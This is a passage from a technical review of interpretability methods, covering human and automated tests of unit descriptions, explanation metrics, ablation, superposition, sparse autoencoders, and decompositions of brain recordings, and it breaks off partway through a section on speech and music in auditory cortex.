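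For two of the networks, the task was repeated with less extreme photographs to choose between. Accuracy dropped sharply when the photographs came from the 99th percentile of the unit's range instead of the very top. With synthesised references, it fell almost to chance. Units that people found easy at the extremes were not reliably easy in the harder task.

This comparison might be unfair if strong and moderate responses had different causes, because the references would then show only what causes the strong ones. Zimmermann and colleagues think this is unlikely, since the units' activations tapered off smoothly and did not form a separate cluster at the top. The smooth taper is some evidence for their view, but two unrelated features could also produce it if their activation ranges overlapped.

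A participant can also solve the task without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating references all show corn, the participant can reject the new photograph that shows corn and choose the other. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what it prefers. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one network, ResNet-50, and 53.6% for another, ViT-B/32.

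The original scores for these two networks were 83% and 80%. After subtracting the new baselines, Colin and colleagues conclude that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable of the two. This reversal depends on using subtraction. Suppose instead that people solve some trials by elimination and, independently, some by understanding the unit, and guess the rest. A baseline of 60% then means that people solve 20% of trials by elimination, and the share they solve by understanding is about 57% for both networks. Neither calculation supports the original ranking.

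An older variant of the task makes elimination harder. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which both new images were the same photograph with a different part covered. The 174 participants had to choose the version that would activate the unit more. They could not rely on recognising the kind of scene, so they had to judge which part of the picture mattered.

Colin and colleagues dropped the choice between two images altogether. Their participants saw a feature's top images, with heat maps of where the feature was active, and then clicked on the place in a new image where they expected it to be active. The score depends on how the clicked point ranks among all the points in the new image's heat map, with the map's mean value fixed at 0.5. If 70% of the points fall below the mean, a click on a point that ranks above 85% of the others scores

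0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.75.

Other participants wrote a short description of each feature and rated their confidence. The features were learned combinations of units from six networks. Colin and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each description fit the most active parts of the top images, and a language model to measure how much the participants agreed with one another.

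People were most confident about the features of a network called DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5, but this network came last for click accuracy and for agreement between descriptions. Descriptions that feel obvious to their writers may therefore be wrong. The clicking test relies on a heat map as the right answer, although a different mapping method gave broadly the same ranking of the networks. Checking a description against the top images ignores everything outside the top of the range, just as the images themselves do.

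### Scores that replace the participants

Experiments with people are too expensive to cover whole networks, so *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces the participants with DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that its makers tuned to match human judgements. The resulting Machine Interpretability Score uses no concept labels.

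Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new image q and a set of reference images E. Each new image gets a score for how much closer it is to the strongly activating references E⁺ than to the weakly activating ones E⁻:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

The probability of a correct choice between the strongly activating image q⁺ and the weakly activating image q⁻ is then

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

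where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability and α controls how decisive the choice is. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The difference is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, and with α = 5, p is σ(2), or 0.88. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

The scores correlated at 0.80 with those of human participants on the same units, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 given that only about 30 people had judged each unit. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to predict which units in two networks would be easiest and hardest, before anyone had tested them. In a new experiment with 236 people, the units predicted to be easy were easier than random ones, and those predicted to be hard were harder.

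They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores. Most of the difference between networks came from their least interpretable units.

A high score means that a unit's top images look alike in a way that sets them apart from its bottom images. It does not show which shared feature the unit responds to, or whether a particular description is right. A low score is also hard to interpret. The top images of the invented roundness unit might be a clock, an orange and a bicycle wheel, which don't look much alike overall, so the unit could get a low score even though one word describes it perfectly. Elimination can also raise the score, because similarity to the weak references counts towards the choice.

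An untrained network already scored above chance, and its top images suggested that its units depended heavily on colour. People can learn to predict such a unit, but this doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

The Monosemanticity Score of Pach and colleagues (2025) is simpler still. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) describes it as a measure of how similar a unit's top images are to one another. The score also depends on how similarity is measured, and it doesn't cover the rest of the unit's range of activations.

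### Testing the rest of the range

The table shows how two descriptions of an invented unit apply to a collection of 10,000 images. The unit responds to dark spots on a pale background.

| Images | Number | Mean response | "Eye" fits | "Dark spot on a pale background" fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-ups of eyes | 15 | 20 | yes | yes |
| Small or half-closed eyes | 985 | 3 | yes | no |
| Buttons, olives and similar | 200 | 15 | no | yes |
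| Everything else | 8,800 | 2 | no | no |

"Eye" and "dark spot on a pale background" both fit all of the top 15 images, so those images alone cannot show which description is better. Over the whole collection, the correlation between the unit's response and whether the description fits is 0.15 for "eye" and 0.98 for "dark spot on a pale background" (treating every image in a row as giving that row's mean response).

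The inputs that activate a unit most strongly can change with the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues identified the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model. For one neuron, a pattern involving song titles seemed to explain the top sentences. When they instead used 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, according to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023).

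Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences and partly to the narrow slice of possible English that any collection of text covers. The second cause applies at least as much to collections of photographs. The researchers recommend running such experiments on several datasets. This would reveal patterns found in only one dataset, but not patterns common to all of them.

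*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives mathematical limits on how far a description's score on the images used to choose it can differ from its score on new ones. It also proposes a procedure that returns a set of candidate descriptions instead of one, with a statistical guarantee for the set. Limits of this kind normally assume that the new images come from the same source as the old ones. If these limits do too, they would not help when the new images come from a different source.

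Even a test on the whole collection can give a wrong result if it uses a poor measure of fit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a unit that responds only to pets. The six test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In the table, *recall* is the share of strongly activating pictures that fit the description, and *precision* is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the unit strongly. IoU is the measure from Network Dissection, here counted over pictures instead of pixels.

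| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't detect a description that is too broad, and precision can't detect one that is too narrow. For a unit that responds to pets, "animal" has the same recall as "pet", and "dog" and "cat" each have the same precision as "pet". Asking people whether a description fits a unit's top images, as Bau and colleagues did, measures only recall.

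Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on the measures used to score descriptions. To simulate a description that is too narrow, they took a good description of a unit and randomly removed half of the images it applied to. To simulate one that is too broad, they randomly added images to the original description until it applied to twice as many. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, and two that combine precision and recall (F1 and AUPRC).

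Most of the failures involved rare features. Suppose a unit responds to 10 images out of 10,000, and a description applies to those 10 and to 10 others. Accuracy, the share of images on which the description and the unit agree, is 99.9%, almost the same as for a perfect description, but the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Even correlation fails if half of the test examples are drawn from those the unit responds to most strongly, as in some studies of language models, because the test then resembles recall.

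Testing a description on images generated from it cannot reveal what else activates the unit, because the images show only what the description names. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such tests favour descriptions that are too narrow. This affects several of the methods in the previous section. Zaigrajew and colleagues used such a test to compare LINE with other methods, and Rott Shaham and colleagues used one to evaluate MAIA. By the same reasoning, Lad and colleagues' checks against digital twins provide little evidence about images that excite a neuron but do not fit its description.

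People could instead label a whole collection of photographs, but this is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that testing one description of one unit this way would cost about $600, with three people judging each image. The labels would also contain many errors. In the paper's trial, online workers gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. If 100 out of 10,000 images show a lizard, a single worker with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them but also wrongly mark 1,287 others.

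Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720 with two changes. First, they mostly showed workers images that activated the unit strongly and that an automatic system rated as likely to fit the description. They gave less weight to judgements of images that were more likely to be chosen, so the estimate still applied to the whole collection. Second, they combined the workers' answers in a way that allowed for mistakes.

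In the study, a method called Linear Explanations best described units over the whole range, outperforming recent methods based on language models. It describes a unit as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. But it takes its terms from the dataset's class labels or from the scores of a network similar to CLIP, so it still depends on named concepts.

### Units with a known answer

For most units, nobody knows the right description, so a test can only compare descriptions with one another. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a unit whose selectivity they have chosen in advance. *FIND* (2023), a benchmark for automated description methods, does this with functions whose structure is known. The method under test chooses inputs, observes the outputs and writes a description, which the benchmark can compare with the true one or use to predict the function's behaviour. *FIND* concluded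 that methods based on language models alone were unlikely to be reliable even at high-level tasks. Current language models are much stronger, so that result is out of date, but the design is still useful.

The same test takes less work on the output units of a classifying network, because each one has been trained to detect a named class. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known concepts to compare measures of how well a description fits a unit. They paired every unit with every description and checked whether each measure scored the correct pairs higher than the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives roughly 0, correlation reached 0.88 and recall 0.67.

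If a method fails on a unit whose preferred feature is already known, that is strong evidence against the method, because known units are the easy case. Success is much weaker evidence for it, because the known feature is normally something a person could name, often a class, and a method that always gave the nearest class name would do very well. That method would also wrongly label the roundness unit a clock detector. A more informative test would include some units that respond to a curve at a certain angle, or to a dark spot on a pale background, but not to any class as a whole.

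Even for an output unit, the correct description is only approximately known, because training determines what the unit should detect but not everything else that activates it. For example, Kreiman's sports-car unit responded more to faces than to houses, which nobody would have learned from its label.

### Changing the image

A description can fit a unit's responses to a whole collection of photographs and still name the wrong feature, because two features may always occur together in the collection. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change one while keeping the other the same.

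Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built two collections of synthetic image pairs to test descriptions of a network's features. The images in each pair differ in exactly one attribute, such as whether a bird's wings are red or blue. They matched features to concepts that people had annotated, then checked whether each feature responded selectively to changes in its matched concept, and in the expected direction. A feature labelled "red wings" should respond less when the wings turn blue, and should not respond to changes in the beak.

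The features again combined several units. When Klotz and colleagues divided a network's activity into more features, the features could match concepts less well, although one might expect finer features to be more specific. The test requires changing an annotated attribute, so it can confirm or reject a named concept but can't suggest one that nobody has annotated.

Researchers can show the edited image directly to a unit in an artificial network. Grosbard and colleagues used edits to check MINE, but they tested the effect only on a model's prediction of the brain's response. Ponce and colleagues showed their synthesised images to living neurons.

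### Removing the unit

All of the tests so far measure a unit's selectivity, not whether the network uses the unit. A unit could respond to every dog and to nothing else, but it would have no effect on the network if its outgoing weights were all zero. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about top images, which can look coherent without showing that a feature influences the network's behaviour. Similarly, brain recordings show when a neuron fires but not what the rest of the brain does with its output.

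Researchers test whether a network uses a unit by removing it (*ablation*), for example by fixing its activation at zero, and measuring how much worse the network performs. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether class-selective units, which respond much more strongly to one class than to the others, are especially important.

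In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, more class-selective units tended to be less important (the correlation was −0.428). Almost all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that class selectivity is a poor predictor of importance and might even harm performance. The evidence supports the first conclusion more directly than the second, because removing units from a trained network does not show how the network would have performed if it had never learned them.

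Ablation can also underestimate a unit's importance. If two units carry the same information, removing either one may have no effect, even though removing both would do serious damage. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that another group confirmed the result for single units, but then removed many units together and found signs that selectivity was beneficial.

Measuring only overall accuracy can hide a unit's importance to a particular class. Suppose a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes, and one unit is essential for recognising a single class but irrelevant to the rest. Removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A unit that helps slightly with every class could easily appear more important by this measure.

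The result may not extend to other kinds of selectivity. *Selectivity considered harmful* also describes a study by Ukita (2018), in which removing units with strong orientation preferences damaged classification more than removing units with weak ones.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos avoided some of these problems by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised class selectivity. This let them compare networks that had learned different amounts of it. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they conclude from these experiments that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that learning it can make them worse. They suggest that studying it in single neurons may distract from understanding how a network works.

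Later findings complicate this conclusion. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Leavitt and Morcos themselves found that encouraging class selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause mistakes), while discouraging it made them more robust to naturalistic changes. The 2023 study also followed networks through training and found that class selectivity is important for learning during the early epochs (passes through the training images). An ablation experiment on the finished network could miss this, because a unit that the network no longer needs may still have helped it learn.

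## Should one describe single units or combinations of units?

Most methods so far describe one unit at a time, which assumes that each unit has a description worth finding. But some units respond to several unrelated things, such as cars and cats. Neuroscientists call this *mixed selectivity*, and people who study artificial networks call such units *polysemantic*. A description of such a unit is just a list, but a combination of that unit with others may have a simpler description.

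Two hypothetical neurons, A and B, each fire 10 spikes at rest. Roundness adds 5 spikes to each. Redness adds 5 to A and takes 5 away from B.

| Image | Neuron A | Neuron B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Green pea | 15 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Red book | 15 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Blue book | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Neuron A responds equally to the pea and the red book, and neuron B responds equally to the tomato and the blue book. Neither neuron has a simple description, but the sum of their responses depends only on roundness, and the difference depends only on redness.

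This example has as many features as neurons. With more features than neurons, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, each feature cannot have a neuron to itself, so some neurons must be mixed. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, networks do represent more features than they have units, by giving each feature its own combination of units. This can work if few features are present at once. Suppose three features share two units, and each produces one of these patterns of activity, measured from the resting level:

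f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of the activity with a feature's pattern shows how strongly that feature is present. If only f₁ is present, the dot products for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative ones gives the right answer. If f₁ and f₂ are both present, the dot product for each of them is only 0.5. If all three are present, their patterns cancel out and the units return to rest.

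### Are combinations easier to interpret?

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for such combinations in artificial networks and brains. They scored each unit or combination with an interpretability index, which is the average similarity between the five images that activate it most. They mainly measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activity that two images cause in an image-classification network.

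Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS on the two-choice task that Zimmermann and colleagues had given to people. LPIPS picked whichever new photograph was closest to one of the unit's nine top images. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, its choices matched people's moderately well, with a score of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The match was worse in later layers, so Klindt and colleagues did most of their analysis on an early layer with 256 units.

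To find combinations, they used k-means to sort images into groups that cause similar activity across the layer. Each group's average activity gives the weights for one combination. The resulting 256 combinations had a higher average index than the 256 units or the combinations from four other methods. This comparison did not involve people, but LPIPS also predicted the combinations' responses better than the units', even for images from the middle of the range. The improvement was largest when they measured similarity by colour, and smaller with LPIPS or the images' class labels.

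Klindt and colleagues also added units together in pairs and calculated

synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

where II is the interpretability index. Most sums were less interpretable than the better of the two units, but a good fraction were more interpretable. The units that were already easiest to interpret gained least. A layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs, so some of the sums will have looked better by chance.

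The method gave similar results on three sets of brain recordings. The first contained the responses of 449 sites in macaque IT to 447 faces and 932 other objects, and k-means found combinations for faces, keyboard keys, characters and round objects. The second contained the responses of 159 face-selective neurons to faces. The third was the Natural Scenes Dataset, where combinations of voxels were easier to predict than single voxels in every visual area of the one person tested this way. The combinations also transferred better between people and between scanning sessions, but they would probably be more repeatable anyway, because combining voxels averages out some of their noise.

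A weakness of these results is that k-means could do well even in a network that has learned nothing. K-means groups images that cause similar activity, and the index is higher for combinations whose top images look similar, so k-means will do well if similar images cause similar activity. Klindt and colleagues tested an untrained network and found that its combinations were already more interpretable than its units, so training did not create the advantage. Training shifted what both units and combinations responded to, from simple properties such as colour towards the class of the object.

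Klindt and colleagues suggest that the brain may use superposition. Their results are consistent with this, but one would also expect them if features simply did not line up with single units, as in the table above. Superposition also requires more features than units, and comparing 256 combinations with 256 units cannot show that there are more.

### Evidence for single units

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same 159 neurons. Without telling it which features to use, they trained a network called a β-VAE to compress pictures of faces into a short list of latent features and reconstruct the faces from that list. The training also penalises latent features that depend on one another, and β sets the size of the penalty.

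Higgins and colleagues predicted each neuron's response to 2,100 faces from the latent features. A neuron got a high alignment score if one latent feature had nearly all the weight in the prediction. One neuron's responses depended mainly on a feature for gender, for example, and another's on a feature for smiling. The β-VAE scored higher than every other model they tried, including a network trained to recognise faces and a handcrafted model of face shape and appearance. With one neuron for each latent feature, 12 neurons were enough to roughly reconstruct faces that were not in the β-VAE's training data.

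When Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons with random mixtures of neurons, the alignment scores fell sharply. This suggests that the individual neurons matter, because if features were spread over the population in an arbitrary way, mixing the neurons should make little difference. But each mixture was a weighted average of all 159 neurons. Averaging so many neurons blurs the differences between them, and because no weights were negative, the mixtures could not include a combination like A − B. The test therefore doesn't show that single neurons align better than well-chosen combinations.

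Klindt and colleagues made that second comparison, using the β-VAEs that Higgins and colleagues had trained. The k-means combinations aligned with the latent features even better than the neurons did. Both studies can therefore be right, because a neuron may align fairly well with a simple feature while some combination of neurons aligns better.

Single neurons also match the latent features less closely than the examples suggest. A single latent feature explained more than half as much of the variance as all 50 features of the handcrafted model for only about 10% of neurons. When 300 people chose names for the latent features from a list, an average of 32% agreed on the same name for a feature, compared with 12% expected by chance. The study also used only frontal, greyscale faces, and the experimenters had selected neurons that responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to other things.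 A neuron that responds to gender among faces might respond to something different among objects.

There is a general reason to expect single units to matter, at least in artificial networks. In a purely linear network, they would not. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains that one could rotate the activity of a layer with any rotation matrix O, and the next layer could undo it:

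W₂O⁻¹(OW₁x) = W₂W₁x

If a network were purely linear, one could rotate a layer's activity and reverse the rotation in the next layer's weights. The network would give the same output, although each unit would respond to something different. Most networks, however, also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, such as setting negative values to zero, and rotating the activity before this step changes the result. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes such units as a *privileged basis*, which encourages features to line up with single units but does not guarantee it.

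Comparisons between networks support this. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that single units in separately trained networks match one another better than chance, even when the networks have different designs or training images. If the units were arbitrary, rotating the axes of a network's activity would not affect the match. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that this alignment is much stronger in human sensory cortex and image networks than in language models. But a unit that recurs across networks need not be simple, since two networks could each learn a unit that responds to both cars and cats.

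The case for describing single units is weaker for voxels. The scanner's grid determines which neurons a voxel contains, so there is little reason to expect one voxel to correspond to one feature.

### Sparse autoencoders

K-means assigns each image to a single group, but an image can be both round and red. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) allows several features to be present at once. Olshausen and Field used a similar idea in the 1990s to explain why neurons in V1 respond to edges. They treated neurons as the simple features that make up an image. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) points out that an SAE reverses this by treating the neurons as the data and looking for simpler features behind them.

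Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An SAE turns the activity x of a layer into a list of features z, then uses z to reconstruct the activity:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The list z is longer than x, often 16 to 64 times as long. Each column of W_dec is the pattern of activity for one feature, and the matching number in z is the strength of that feature. Training minimises

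L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

averaged over many inputs. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous features.

Without the second term, many answers would be equally good. In the example with three features and two units, the activity (1, 0) could come from feature strengths of (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) or (3, 2, 2), because equal amounts of the three features cancel out. These strengths sum to 1, 4 and 7, so the penalty favours (1, 0, 0), which is the right answer if few features are usually present at once.

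Each feature has a strength for every image, so researchers can label it as they would a unit, for instance by captioning the images where it is strongest or using an agent such as MAIA. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies SAEs to image networks such as CLIP and DINOv2. It argues that a feature should be understandable and should also support controlled experiments and precise changes to the network's behaviour.

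SAE features seem to be less clear-cut for images than for text. In one network that processes both, *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports average monosemanticity scores of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text in the same layer. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that such scores depend strongly on which network is used to measure the similarity between a feature's top images, and that some networks inflate them. So the gap between images and text may come partly from how monosemanticity is measured.

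### Random and untrained baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 random features into 100 units, with about 20 features present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance in the units' activity, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well without finding most of the features that produced it.

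Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on language models while holding some parts of the SAEs at or near their random starting values. Automatic descriptions fit the features of these restricted SAEs almost as well as those of fully trained ones (0.87 compared with 0.90). The restricted SAEs also did about as well as fully trained ones when the researchers used single features to detect concepts or edit the model's output.

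A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. Trained features may still be better than random ones, since one of the restricted designs let each feature's pattern move up to about 37 degrees from its starting direction, which leaves room for a lot of learning. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises the same doubt by randomising the network instead of the SAE. Both sets of tests concern language models, but the untrained network in Klindt and colleagues' study supports the same conclusion for images.

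### BrainExplore

Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025), in *BrainExplore*, used SAEs and three older methods to look for patterns across voxels. They took about 40,000 voxels from each of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and analysed each visual region separately. Each person had seen only about 10,000 photographs, so they used an encoding model to predict the responses to another 120,000. The procedure has four steps:

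1. Each method finds a set of voxel patterns that add up, with different weights, to approximate every response in the region.
2. For each of the most promising patterns, a model captions the 16 photographs with the highest weights, six from the recorded responses and ten from the predicted ones. A language model then suggests what the photographs have in common.
3. Wasserman and colleagues merge the suggestions from more than 10,000 patterns into a dictionary of about 1,300 concepts. Other models decide which concepts apply to each photograph.
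4. Every pattern gets a score for every concept, based on the share of its top 0.2% of photographs to which the concept applies. Rare concepts count for up to twice as much. Half of the photographs determine the best match, and the other half provide the final score.

The table shows how many concepts scored above 0.5 for at least one pattern, averaged over the eight people.

| Method | Recorded responses only | With predicted responses |
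|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 20 | 78 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | 19 | 61 |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | 11 | 207 |
| SAE | 104 | 219 |
| SAE and ICA together | 105 | 250 |

The SAE found patterns for many more concepts than single voxels did. In the extrastriate body area, a region that responds to bodies, these included surfing, tennis, hands and brushing teeth. But with recorded responses only, single voxels did better than the combinations found by PCA, NMF or ICA. Sparsity seems to help, though less than one might expect. In tests on one person, the largest autoencoder matched 18.2% of the concepts with no sparsity penalty and 25.0% with the strongest.

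ICA went from last place to near the top once Wasserman and colleagues added predicted responses. These contain no measurement noise, which probably explains some of the improvement. But a model computes them from the photographs, so any bias in the model toward certain features can influence the patterns. Wasserman and colleagues say that their decompositions use no image features, but this is strictly true only of those trained on recorded responses.

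The score is also fairly lenient. Rare concepts count double, so one can pass 0.5 when it applies to just over a quarter of a pattern's top photographs. Like any score based on top images, it provides little information about the rest of the pattern's range of responses. The comparison does not include random combinations of voxels, which would show how many concepts a method could match without finding any real structure.

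Wasserman and colleagues found similar concepts in different people's brains, but the concepts were often no more similar within a region than between regions. In the fusiform face area, the overlap between two people's concepts averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not significantly higher than when they assigned regions to the people at random. The overlap was significantly higher than with random assignment in only two of the nine regions when they compared pairs of people, but in six when they compared all eight people. They agree that confirming new patterns will require experiments designed for the purpose.

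### Why the answer is not unique

All of these decompositions face the same mathematical problem. Put the responses in a table X, with a row for each unit and a column for each image. A decomposition writes it as

X = WH

where each column of W is a pattern across units and each row of H gives the strength of one pattern in every image. For any invertible matrix R,

X = (WR)(R⁻¹H)

because R and R⁻¹ cancel. WR and R⁻¹H therefore reproduce the responses exactly as well as W and H, although the patterns may look completely different. More recordings from the same units would not help.

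In the example of the two neurons, H could contain the sum and the difference:

W = [½ ½; ½ −½]

H = [30 30 20 20; 10 0 10 0]

A semicolon starts a new row, and the columns of H are the tomato, pea, red book and blue book. Setting R = W⁻¹ turns WR into the identity matrix and R⁻¹H into the original responses, so the "patterns" are now neurons A and B. The data therefore give no reason to prefer roundness and redness over the neurons.

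The choice has to come from an assumption, and different assumptions give different answers:

- PCA looks for uncorrelated components that explain as much variance as possible. If the four images are equally common, A and B are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and so do the sum and the difference. PCA has no reason to prefer either pair.
- ICA looks for components that are statistically independent. The sum reveals nothing about the difference, but if A is 20, B must be 10. ICA therefore favours the sum and the difference.
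- Sparsity also favours them, because the difference is zero for two of the images and the neurons' responses are never zero.
- NMF allows no negative numbers in W or H. It therefore rules out the sum and the difference, because B is half the sum *minus* half the difference.

The mix of images also affects what ICA and PCA find, even if the neurons respond to each image as before. Suppose that 40% of the images are tomatoes, 40% blue books, 10% peas and 10% red books. Roundness and redness now tend to occur together, so ICA can no longer pick them out by their independence. PCA now singles out neurons A and B, because A varies much more than B.

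Like the categories in a localizer, these assumptions limit in advance what kind of answer the analysis can give, although they are more general, since "independent" does not mention faces or places. This applies to the analyses that have recovered responses to faces, places and food, and to the β-VAE, whose latent features match single neurons partly because of what its training rewards. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* (Soulos and Isik, 2024) applied a similar kind of model to human fMRI and describes it as "enforcing statistical independence between dimensions". If age and hair length are related in the photographs, or in the brain, independence may be the wrong thing to look for.

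One practical response is to use several methods and see which patterns recur. In BrainExplore, adding ICA to the SAE raised the number of matched concepts from 219 to 250, so each method missed some that the other found. A pattern that both methods find is less likely to be a product of either method's assumptions, though both could still reflect the same quirk in the photographs.

Researchers also have to decide how many components to look for. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that information about natural scenes is spread over a very large number of dimensions that are shared between people. An analysis that keeps only a few components may describe each one clearly but leave out most of what the region represents.

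## Do known categories appear when none are assumed?

Faces, places and bodies dominate research on the higher stages of vision. This may be because they matter most to the visual system, or because researchers have tested for them most often. One way to find out is to analyse the responses to many images without grouping the images beforehand, and see whether the same categories appear.

### Sorting voxels by their responses

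For *Data-driven functional clustering reveals dominance of face, place, and body selectivity* (2012), Vul, Lashkari and colleagues scanned 11 people while each viewed 69 images of animals, bodies, cars, faces, scenes, shoes, tools, trees and vases. The participants only had to report whether each image was drifting left or right, which didn't require recognising it. The analysis used each voxel's response to every image, but no information about the nine categories.

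Each voxel therefore had a profile of 69 numbers. Voxels near a large blood vessel or close to the scanner's receiver give stronger signals whatever they respond to, so Vul and colleagues scaled every profile to a vector length of 1. For example, responses of (4, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) to three images become the same profile. An algorithm then sorted voxels with similar profiles into 10 groups, which Vul and colleagues call systems, without using the voxels' locations in the brain.

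This kind of algorithm always returns as many groups as the researcher requests, even from meaningless data. Vul and colleagues therefore sorted each person's voxels separately and measured how well the profiles agreed with those of the whole group. For comparison, they shuffled the image labels differently for each person, which preserves any structure within one brain but removes what the brains have in common. Seven of the 10 systems agreed better than chance.

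Of the three most consistent systems, one responded most strongly to bodies, one to faces and one to scenes. Three others resembled profiles from the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, and probably reflect simple visual properties. The remaining system responded strongly to bodies and animals but weakly to faces and trees, so neither "animate" nor "living" describes it. Vul and colleagues could not explain this system, but its voxels lay in a similar place in different people, so it is less likely to be a chance result.

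Vul and colleagues estimate that about 10^19 different profiles are possible over 69 images, and conclude that faces, places and bodies are prominent because of how the brain works and not just because researchers looked for them. The results are good evidence that these three stand out from the other six categories. But all 10^19 profiles concern the same 69 images, which included no food or written words. The experiment therefore could not have found the already known region that responds to words, which the paper mentions in its introduction.

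### Speech and music

Vul and colleagues assigned each voxel to a single system, although a voxel may contain several populations of neurons with different preferences. Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015), in *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, instead treated each voxel's response as a mixture. They measured responses to 165 two-second sounds in 10 participants.

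They started with 280 everyday sounds and dropped 42 that listeners online had trouble recognising. From the rest, they chose the 160 that people said they heard most often, then added five clips of foreign speech. They then broke down the responses of 11,065 voxels into components, each with a response to every sound and a weight in every voxel.

Because such a decomposition is not unique, Norman-Haignere and colleagues added the assumption that a component's weights across voxels do not follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The sum of independent quantities is usually closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves, just as the total of ten dice is closer to one than the roll of a single die. If the true components have weights far from a bell curve, mixtures of them will tend to be closer to one, so the algorithm looks for the components whose weights are furthest from a bell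 curve.

This is plausible if neurons with similar preferences lie close together, because each component would then have large weights in a few voxels and small weights in the rest. The algorithm found weights with this pattern, although it could also have found other kinds. A second algorithm, which didn't require the weights of different components to be uncorrelated, produced very similar results.

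Six components explained more than 80% of the repeatable variation, and adding more did not improve predictions of new data. Four of the six responded to acoustic properties: low frequencies, high frequencies, rapid changes over time, and pitch. The two frequency components lay in the parts of the primary auditory cortex that other experiments had already linked to low and high tones. This match is reassuring because the algorithm had no information about location.

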